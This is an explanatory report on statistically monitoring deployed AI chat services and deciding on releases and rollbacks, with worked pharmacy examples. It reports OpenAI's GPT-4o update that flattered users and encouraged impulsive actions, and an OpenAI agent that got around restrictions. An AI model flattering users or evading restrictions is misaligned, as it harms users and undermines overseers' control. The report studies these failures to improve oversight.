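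A random sample of messages is the simplest choice, but small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the pharmacist from the earlier example reads 200 answers and finds four bad ones, the failure rate in the sample is 2%, which just meets the service's target of 98 good answers in 100. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so the service's real failure rate could be twice what the target allows.

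With random sampling, the pharmacist also spends most of the time on easy questions. The chain could instead pick 100 answers about drug interactions, which make up 5% of its traffic, and 100 about everything else. If 10 of the first group and one of the second are bad, 5.5% of the sample is bad. But the estimate for the whole service has to weight each group by its share of traffic, which gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. Without the weights, the estimate would be almost four times as high.

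### People and models as graders

Human experts are the usual standard for grading, but they do not always agree. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply in a serious mental health conversation was desirable. Calling a grader "99% accurate" on such replies makes little sense, because many of them have no agreed right answer. The statistical methods below mostly assume that people have settled their disagreements and that the resulting label is correct.

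People are also too slow and expensive to read millions of conversations, so companies use models for most of the work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

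The researchers checked both models against human labels. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so the final counts miss at least a tenth of them. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a weak test, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

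Opus rated about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) as severe for distorted beliefs. A false positive rate of one in 1,300 would produce the same figure even if there were no real cases. Summaries of the conversations rated severe make it very unlikely that all of them were false alarms, but the published agreement figure is far too coarse to show whether the real rate is 0.076% or half that.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

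If a company knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the result. Suppose that a model grades 10,000 of the pharmacy's answers and flags 150 of them, or 1.5%. Earlier checks by pharmacists suggest that it flags 80% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of good ones (its specificity). Let f be the share of answers flagged, r the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and q the specificity. The flags include bad answers that the grader caught and good answers that it wrongly flagged, so

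f = s r + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (f + q − 1) / (s + q − 1) = (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.63%.

About 51 of the 150 flagged answers are bad, and the other 99 are false alarms. The grader also missed about 13 bad answers, so the true rate of bad answers is less than half the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

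The result depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the flagged share at 1.5% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity of the grader | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0% |
| 98.8% | 0.38% |
| 99.0% | 0.63% |
| 99.2% | 0.88% |
| 99.5% | 1.26% |

An error of half a percentage point in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate to 0.72%, and changing it to 90% lowers the estimate to 0.56%.

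Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that takes uncertainty about the grader into account. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² q(1 − q)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + q − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers the model graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad answers that people used to check it. If the pharmacists checked the grader on 1,000 good answers and 100 bad ones, the estimate is 0.63% plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points. Even after 10,000 graded answers, the chain cannot rule out a failure rate of practically zero or of 1.4%. About 86% of the variance comes from the specificity, so having the model grade another million answers would hardly help. The pharmacists would have to read more good answers, which is dull work but much more useful.

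They also can't measure the sensitivity by rereading only the flagged answers, because the bad answers the grader missed are among the 9,850 it passed. If 13 of those 9,850 are bad, a pharmacist who reads 100 of them has only a 12% chance of finding any of the bad ones.

Published studies often have to rely on small checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. Among the pairs that people had also labelled, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then used these error rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout. With three mistakes in 94, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals include this uncertainty but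 cannot account for error rates that vary between kinds of pairs.

This assumption is especially risky when a company compares two versions of a service. For example, both versions might have a true failure rate of 0.63%, but the grader's specificity might fall from 99% to 98.5% on the new version's longer answers. The grader will then flag 2.0% of those answers. If the company still corrects for a specificity of 99%, it will estimate a failure rate of 1.26% and wrongly conclude that the update doubled the rate.

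*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using the same error rates for two models reversed the result of a comparison, with apparently high confidence. Fiedler recommends first checking the correction's denominator, J = s + q − 1, separately for each model. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for another's.

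An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate that people found in a small sample. It then adjusts this rate by comparing the grader's results on that sample with its results on a much larger one. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined form of this method worked better with weak graders, but the method needs new human labels for each version. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the small sample has a different mix of answers from the large one. A company with a live service can largely avoid this bias by drawing both samples at random from the same week's traffic. For a service that changes often, paying for new labels seems safer than relying on old error rates.

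### Ratings, complaints and outcomes that nobody sees

Users' ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but the people who give them are unlikely to be typical. A practitioner at one of NIST's workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. If 90% of a service's users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones, only 47% of the ratings will be positive. If a newspaper article about the service then leads twice as many dissatisfied users to leave a rating, the figure will fall to 31%, even though the service's answers are just as good as before.

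Ratings can also be too favourable. Sharma and colleagues found, in feedback from Claude users, that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Many people were asking for validation and were presumably pleased to get it. A company that trained or chose its models by these ratings could make the problem worse. More weighting or a larger sample would not fix this, because the ratings measure whether users liked the answer and the company wants to know whether it was good for them.

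Complaints have similar biases, so they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. They can still be a good way to detect faults, as they were for most of those Anthropic described in its postmortems. A hundred detailed reports of Chinese characters in English answers show that something is wrong, even if nobody knows how many users saw such characters and didn't report them.

The outcome that matters often comes late or never appears in the log. For example, Sharma and colleagues could tell that a user had acted on a distorted belief, or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, only if the user returned to the same conversation and said so. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They regard both figures as probable lower bounds.

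Companies therefore use substitutes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of counting patients who return to hospital within 30 days when the outcome of interest takes 90 days to observe. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. A pharmacy chain might count how many customers phone a pharmacist after using the chat service, since a good answer should make the call unnecessary. But calls would also fall if the chain made its phone number harder to find, so it would need to follow up with a few customers regularly to check that fewer calls still meant better answers.

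### Clio and the price of privacy

A grader with fixed instructions finds only what somebody told it to look for. To discover unexpected uses and problems, staff would have to read a great many private conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose, has models read the conversations and shows staff only summaries of large groups. It works in several steps:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
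2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Software and models arrange the groups into a hierarchy that staff can explore, from broad subjects such as writing help down to thousands of narrow ones.

To protect privacy, the models must leave out private information when they describe a conversation and when they summarise a group. Clio also discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private details. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

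Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has drawbacks. Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one case will not form a group. Summaries also lose detail, and they cannot show what users intended or did afterwards. Clio gives users much less privacy when Anthropic uses it to investigate abuse than when it studies ordinary use. In abuse investigations, Anthropic turns off two of the protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

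The four measures have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used artificial medical conversations on a local copy of Clio to show that private information can still leak through all the layers. Anthropic, which now calls Clio Anthropic Insights, began a pilot with outside researchers in August 2026. It reported that an outside privacy audit had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit did not consider capable enough attackers.

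### Why averages hide local faults

Clio's groups can also help show where a service or its safeguards work badly. Anthropic compared how often its safety classifiers flagged conversations in each group with another model's ratings of how worrying those conversations were. The two agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people who were asking for help with a CV or discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. Sharma and colleagues also found differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations in their data.

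Noticing a small fault in an overall average can take an enormous sample. Suppose that a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and lowers the success rate on them from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls from 80% to 79.84%. To compare two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of graded requests needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

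The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the overall averages, n is about 980,000. If engineers know which requests went to the suspect servers and compare only those requests with similar ones sent to other servers, they need about 80 in each group.

Usually nobody knows in advance where the fault is. The company could divide its traffic into 100 segments by server, model and type of request, and test each one separately. To avoid many false alarms, it would have to make each test stricter, which raises the number of requests needed to about 190 per segment, or 19,000 per version. That is still about a fiftieth of the number needed to test the overall average. This approach works only if the fault falls neatly into one of the segments, and the company can create segments only from information it recorded.

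### What kinds of drift are there?

A measurement can change because the service changed or because the world around it did. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three changes in the data that a medical model receives. Here x is the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has flu.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
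| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | The right answer for a given input, p(y given x) | A clinic starts seeing older patients |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, p(y) | What each condition looks like, p(x given y) | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The inputs, p(x) | New medical guidelines change what counts as a correct answer |

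In a chat service, concept drift can occur when a new safety warning about a medicine makes last month's correct answer wrong, even though customers are asking the same question. All three definitions assume that the model stays fixed, so a company that keeps editing its prompts also has to watch for changes in the service's own behaviour.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to detect a change in the inputs. It compares two samples of a single number, such as the length of customers' questions. Let F₁(x) be the share of last month's questions with at most x words, and F₂(x) the same share for this week. The test computes the largest gap between them,

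D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

If 40% of last month's questions had at most 20 words and 55% of this week's do, D is at least 0.15. With 200 questions in each sample, a D above about 0.136 is significant at the 5% level, so the chain can conclude that the questions have changed. The test handles only one number at a time. Other tests can compare whole texts after software has turned them into long lists of numbers, but they typically need larger samples.

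A statistically significant change may be harmless. With a million questions in each sample, a gap of only 0.002 is enough for significance, and some chart would probably show "drift" every week. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore changes that do not make the model substantially worse. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a direct test of performance. If M₀ is the success rate before release and M₁ the rate now, the test looks for evidence that M₀ − M₁ exceeds a tolerance τ chosen beforehand. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but it needs correct labels for recent cases, which can be late, expensive or unavailable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of labelling by combining a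 few true labels with many generated by a model.

### Checking the dashboard every day

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests every day whether that day's answers were worse than its target, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing is wrong and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the tests share data and the chance after 20 days is about 25%, but it keeps rising for as long as the testing continues. A dashboard with 50 charts makes the problem worse, because at a 5% rate two or three of them will give a false alarm on an ordinary day.

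For a single measurement, an anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit, no matter how often people look at the results or when they stop. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the service meets its target.

The chain's target is a failure rate of at most 2%. The bet starts with a capital of 1. Each time the grader finds a bad answer, the capital doubles, and each time it passes an answer, the capital is multiplied by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the failure rate is exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is

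0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. Statisticians call a running capital of this kind an e-process.

A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. This follows from Ville's inequality, which says that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The chain can therefore check the capital after every answer and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the service meets its target, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. For example, six bad answers among the first 50 would bring the capital to about 26 and trigger the alarm, but five would bring it only to about 13. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes the same rule for AI agents, with a check after each tool call, so that software can stop a risky task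 or pass it to a person partway through.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed faults. If the true failure rate rises to 4%, this bet typically raises the alarm after about 400 graded answers, which take the pharmacist two weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, about 90 answers are enough. But at 2.5% the capital tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound, because a bet designed to detect a doubling is too large for such a small rise. More advanced methods adjust the size of the bet as results come in.

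A long period of good service also shrinks the capital. After 1,000 answers with a 1% failure rate, the capital would be about one millionth, and the bet would then need roughly 2,000 more answers to detect a rise to 4%. The chain could start a new bet every month, but each would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Do the guarantees hold for live services?

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical AI needs statistical guarantees because current monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and starts only after someone has noticed a problem. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. A test with a stated error rate and a threshold chosen in advance gives a regulator something to check and makes it harder for a company to explain away a month of poor results.

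*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* makes the broader proposal that an audit should continually estimate the risk that a system is violating a stated limit, such as a limit on unfair treatment or unsafe answers. Someone first has to choose the limit, and this choice can decide the result. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because Black defendants had a higher rate of false positives. The tool's developer replied that it was fair because its scores were calibrated across groups. The two sides disagreed about what fairness required, so better statistics could not have settled the dispute.

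Both papers argue for a direction of research, and neither demonstrates its approach on a live chat service. Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out language models, which they think add problems such as changing prompts and random variation in the answers. Their tests assume that the cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution.

Messages in a live service are often not independent. Those in one conversation resemble each other, and a fault like Anthropic's "sticky" routing can ruin all of them at once. If a sample contains k messages from each conversation and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large as for independent messages. With 10 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 messages contain only about as much information as 180 independent ones. A test that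 assumes independence would greatly understate the uncertainty in the average.

The betting test has a similar weakness. Its guarantee holds only if the chance that the next answer fails never exceeds 2%, whatever happened before. If one bad answer makes another likely in the same conversation, the capital can grow quickly even though the service meets its target on average. Sampling one message per conversation largely solves this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of treating pairs from the same paper as independent.

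Other violations are harder to correct. A company may change its system prompt in the middle of a test period, or customers may learn to avoid questions that the service answers badly, which makes the service look better. The company may also replace the grader with a newer model that has different error rates. The best defence is probably to record every such change, start a new test period after it, and keep a fixed set of old answers for checking each new grader.

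### Failures too rare to count

If a grader examines n independent answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate r reasonably compatible with this result, the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n. The bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 answers with no failures found, and about three in a million after a million. These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to 3.75/n.

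Some failures are so dangerous that even three in a million would be too many. If a failure occurs once in ten million answers, a service that answers a hundred million questions a day would produce about ten such failures daily, but a sample of a million answers would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000).

Rare failures are hard to pick out even when they appear in the sample. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would find 80 of these and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so about one in every 126 flagged messages would be a real case. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially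 as its methods improve.

OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty as well as measuring live traffic. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced the share of unsatisfactory replies from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a relative fall of 65%. The difficult conversations showed much more clearly that the update had helped, but they overstated the improvement in actual use.

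## How do organisations decide to release, change or withdraw an update?

Even with measurements, someone has to judge whether an improvement is large enough to justify a release, whether the new version has become worse in a way that nobody measured, and when to go back to the old one. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after good test results and a favourable A/B test, and began withdrawing it four days later.

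### The release and update loop

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its assistant to ask about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller, and an engineer drafts a new sentence for the system prompt. The change would typically go through these steps, where "offline" means that no customer receives the answers.

| Step | Who usually decides | Evidence they have |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The engineer or pharmacist who noticed the problem | Complaints, and bad answers from the weekly sample |
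| Test it offline | Engineers | Grades for the old and new prompts on the same saved questions |
| Try it on a small share of traffic | Engineers and the product manager | A few days of real answers, ratings and phone calls to pharmacists |
| Widen the release | The product manager, or senior managers if the change is risky | The same measures for more customers |
| Watch | The engineer on call that week | Alerts, complaints and graded samples |
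| Investigate | The engineer on call and whoever wrote the change | Logs, and attempts to reproduce the fault |
| Keep, amend or roll back | The engineer on call in an emergency, otherwise the product manager | Whatever the investigation has found so far |
| Add a new test | Engineers and pharmacists | The questions that the assistant answered badly |

Companies merge or skip steps, and job titles vary, but most of this loop was in use before ChatGPT. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems, from self-driving cars to chatbots. Ten described releasing changes in stages. One team launched a customer-support chatbot by raising its share of traffic very slowly. When the chatbot suggested something odd, a product person would ask the engineers whether to add a rule to filter it out.

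The final decision was often commercial. At one company, the product team approved a full release if significantly more people subscribed. Another company put certain customers first, such as hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic, so it sometimes blocked changes that improved the average result.

An agent has more parts that can change. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a company may need to track for each release. It cites a proposal to set criteria for rollback and, before releasing more widely, to replay old tasks, run the agent in a sandbox, do a canary release and get an independent review. A company can keep excellent records without anyone having the power to stop a bad release, and the survey distinguishes between recording what is in a release and enforcing a decision about it.

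Software can make some of these decisions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a program that tested an application built on a language model and decided whether each version could go forward. It approved 36 of 38 runs. It rejected the first two, in which a measure called evidence coverage fell to 50%, below the minimum of 56%. No approved version failed a later run during the four-week study. This is weak evidence that the program can distinguish good versions from bad ones, because it approved every run after the second and the study judged those approvals by the program's own criteria.

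Other companies require a person to make the decision. *AURA* (2026) describes a system in which language models diagnose problems in a recommendation service and suggest changes to its code. Engineers may dismiss any suggestion, and a named person is responsible for every change that reaches users.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the combined model.

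Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals score answers on whether they are correct or safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

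Adding a signal can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 1.0. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.68. At 50%, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. OpenAI has not given the real weights, but it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

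OpenAI's offline tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly checked for harm caused by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic.

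Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to release the update.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring showed that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

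Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI that the update was sycophantic. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The Decoder reports that the version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it to prioritise engagement. If this report is right, OpenAI's process had already found the fault, and an extra test might have made little difference. On OpenAI's account, though, a test that measured sycophancy could have given managers a result that was harder to ignore than testers' vague worries.

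It is also uncertain how far thumbs-up ratings caused the behaviour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may have combined to produce the behaviour. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. This is consistent with how much editing the prompt helped, although a new prompt can also hide a fault that came from training.

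The rollback did not necessarily give users a good model either, because a rollback undoes only the latest change. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but The Decoder reports that it had its own problems with sycophancy.

### Why did users approve of a worse model?

Imagine 1,000 conversations in which people ask for advice. In 800, a good answer is also welcome. In the other 200, the user has a bad idea, such as stopping a medicine without telling a doctor. An honest model gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, so 80% of all users approve. A flattering model praises the bad ideas and gets a thumbs-up from 90% of both groups. Approval rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of good answers falls from 1,000 to 800.

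Training a model on approval pushes it towards flattery, and a company that also judges the result by approval will see it as a success. Some participants in NIST's workshops raised the general danger, which they called Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

OpenAI did not use exactly the same data for both purposes, since its A/B tests also looked at which of two answers people preferred and how they used the product. But these measures were not very independent of the ratings, because a flattering answer can also win a side-by-side comparison and bring people back to ChatGPT.

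Ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored its users' opinions would build a worse product. The solution is to judge an update by at least one measure that is hard to improve just by pleasing the user. For example, a pharmacist who wasn't part of the conversation can check whether the advice was sound. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when people come to regret the advice they received, but won't help much when someone stays happy for months with a model that confirms their delusions.

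In hindsight, it seems obvious that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. But testers probably also feel uneasy about some updates that turn out to be fine, and without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell whether blocking every update that makes them uneasy would be a good rule. Still, OpenAI could easily have delayed the release, asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, written a few hundred similar prompts, and compared the old and new models on them.

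OpenAI promised that in future, behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and fuller release notes, and considered an "alpha" phase for volunteers to try some models early. Before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

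OpenAI has since measured sycophancy in GPT-5 and reported improvements. According to the August 2025 system card, the main non-reasoning model scored 0.052 on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These improvements are large, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader produced the scores for training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on that grader.

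The later deployment simulations also count replies that reinforce delusions, so OpenAI now looks for some of this harm before release. The scores don't show whether its managers would now side with testers who have doubts about an update that did well in an A/B test. The temptation to favour the A/B test remains. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-5 but also brought back a warmer tone.

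### Nubank's simulated customers

Most companies build services on other companies' models and cannot choose the reward signals used to train them, but they can decide what to release to customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a large Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before a live trial. The agents handle requests about bank cards, such as tracking a new card or ordering a replacement.

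The team first states a hypothesis, for instance that a new prompt will stop the agent from transferring customers to human staff unnecessarily, and decides what result would justify a live trial. A simulator called Snowglobe then creates customers with different problems and ways of writing, who talk to both the current agent and the updated version. When an agent tries to look up or replace a card, the simulator intercepts the request and invents a plausible result, so no real account is affected. Another model grades the conversations. If the updated version meets the team's criterion, it can go into an A/B test with real customers. Otherwise the team revises it.

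In one round, the starting version of a new agent made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three of the four revisions did worse, with rates between 28.8% and 34.0%. The last revision, whose prompt the team had changed using examples from the simulation, did better, at 16.0%. If the simulation was accurate, testing the revisions there first kept three worse versions from reaching customers.

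The team later tried 29 combinations of open-weight models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It chose Qwen3.5 even though the model failed a test on looking up information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the current model. The team improved the prompt to reduce these failures before the live trial.

| Live A/B test | Cases resolved without asking for human help | Customer recommendation score |
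|---|---|---|
| New agent against its predecessor | +4.90 percentage points | +36.69 points |
| Qwen3.5 against the previous model | +8.82 percentage points | −1.21 points (not significant) |

The recommendation score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the percentage of critics. It is a useful check on the other measure because customers who gave up on reaching a person should lower the score.

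The gain of 36.69 points is over an older agent that could handle fewer kinds of request, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulation. Nubank's claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has the same problem. Ten versions of the old agent took 212 days and five versions of the new one took 22 days, but the team had also gained experience and could reuse earlier prompts and tools.

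The team checked the simulator by comparing simulated and real conversations for four versions of the old agent. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation of 0.74 high, but four of the 24 possible orders are at least as close to the right one as the simulation's, so a random guess would do as well one time in six.

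The simulated customers also wrote too much, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. Experts who read a mixture of conversations recognised 35 of the 50 simulated ones. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, so a test of the simulator by an independent team would be valuable.

Even an imperfect simulator can find faults that don't depend on how customers talk. Nubank's simulator caught failed tool calls and a server configuration that lacked the software to read the agent's tool requests. But it invents the tools' results, so it can't show whether the real card system is slow or changes the wrong record.

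*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that Meta uses to test new code for its recommendation services. The platform replays recorded user requests through the code and lets some of the resulting calls reach live systems. This catches faults between services that an isolated test would miss, and catches them earlier than a canary release would. But it can also cause faults in live systems. In one test, new code sent malformed data to a shared prediction service, and some of that service's servers could not answer requests until they were restarted.

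Meta now sends test traffic to separate copies of a service where it can, stops experiments that seem to be causing errors, and limits how many shared servers an experiment can reach. Over 90 days, the copies shut down abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the servers that handle real requests.

### Turning incidents into tests

The last step of the loop, studying live failures and updating the test data, is easy to neglect because the emergency is over by then. Ten of the 18 engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said their teams did this to prevent similar failures. At one company, three people met weekly to go through every failed prediction, and analysts then collected more cases like them. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), a later paper from the same project, also describes engineers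 frequently documenting live failures for this purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to an agent after the agent got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these incidents before restoring limited access, and found that improving the model's performance on these tests also made it safer in real use.

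Such tests have two weaknesses. They only cover failures that somebody noticed, so tests based on complaints would include few cases of flattery that users enjoyed. And if engineers train a model on the same incidents they use to test it, a pass may only mean that the model has learned those cases. The pharmacy chain could reduce the second problem by using half of its incidents to improve the assistant and keeping the other half for tests. It should also vary the medicines and wording in its tests, to check that a fix for ibuprofen also works for naproxen.

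### What practitioners say they do

Few companies publish their release decisions in as much detail as OpenAI and Nubank, so the best evidence about ordinary practice comes from interviews and surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main survey results on 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

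Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. One reason was that building a test set in regulated fields could take months of expert work. Another was that teams might not find out until later whether an output was correct. For example, a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait.

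Among the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checks and 52% used a model as a judge. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams depend primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the percentages do not show which mattered most. The interviews support the conclusion better, because every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results, typically those the judge gave with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

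Many teams also limited what could go wrong. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams released an agent to their own employees first, since mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could watch it more closely. Starting with employees seems a sensible response to weak tests, but it does not work for every product. A pharmacy's employees, for example, know much more about medicines than its customers do, so they may not run into the same problems.

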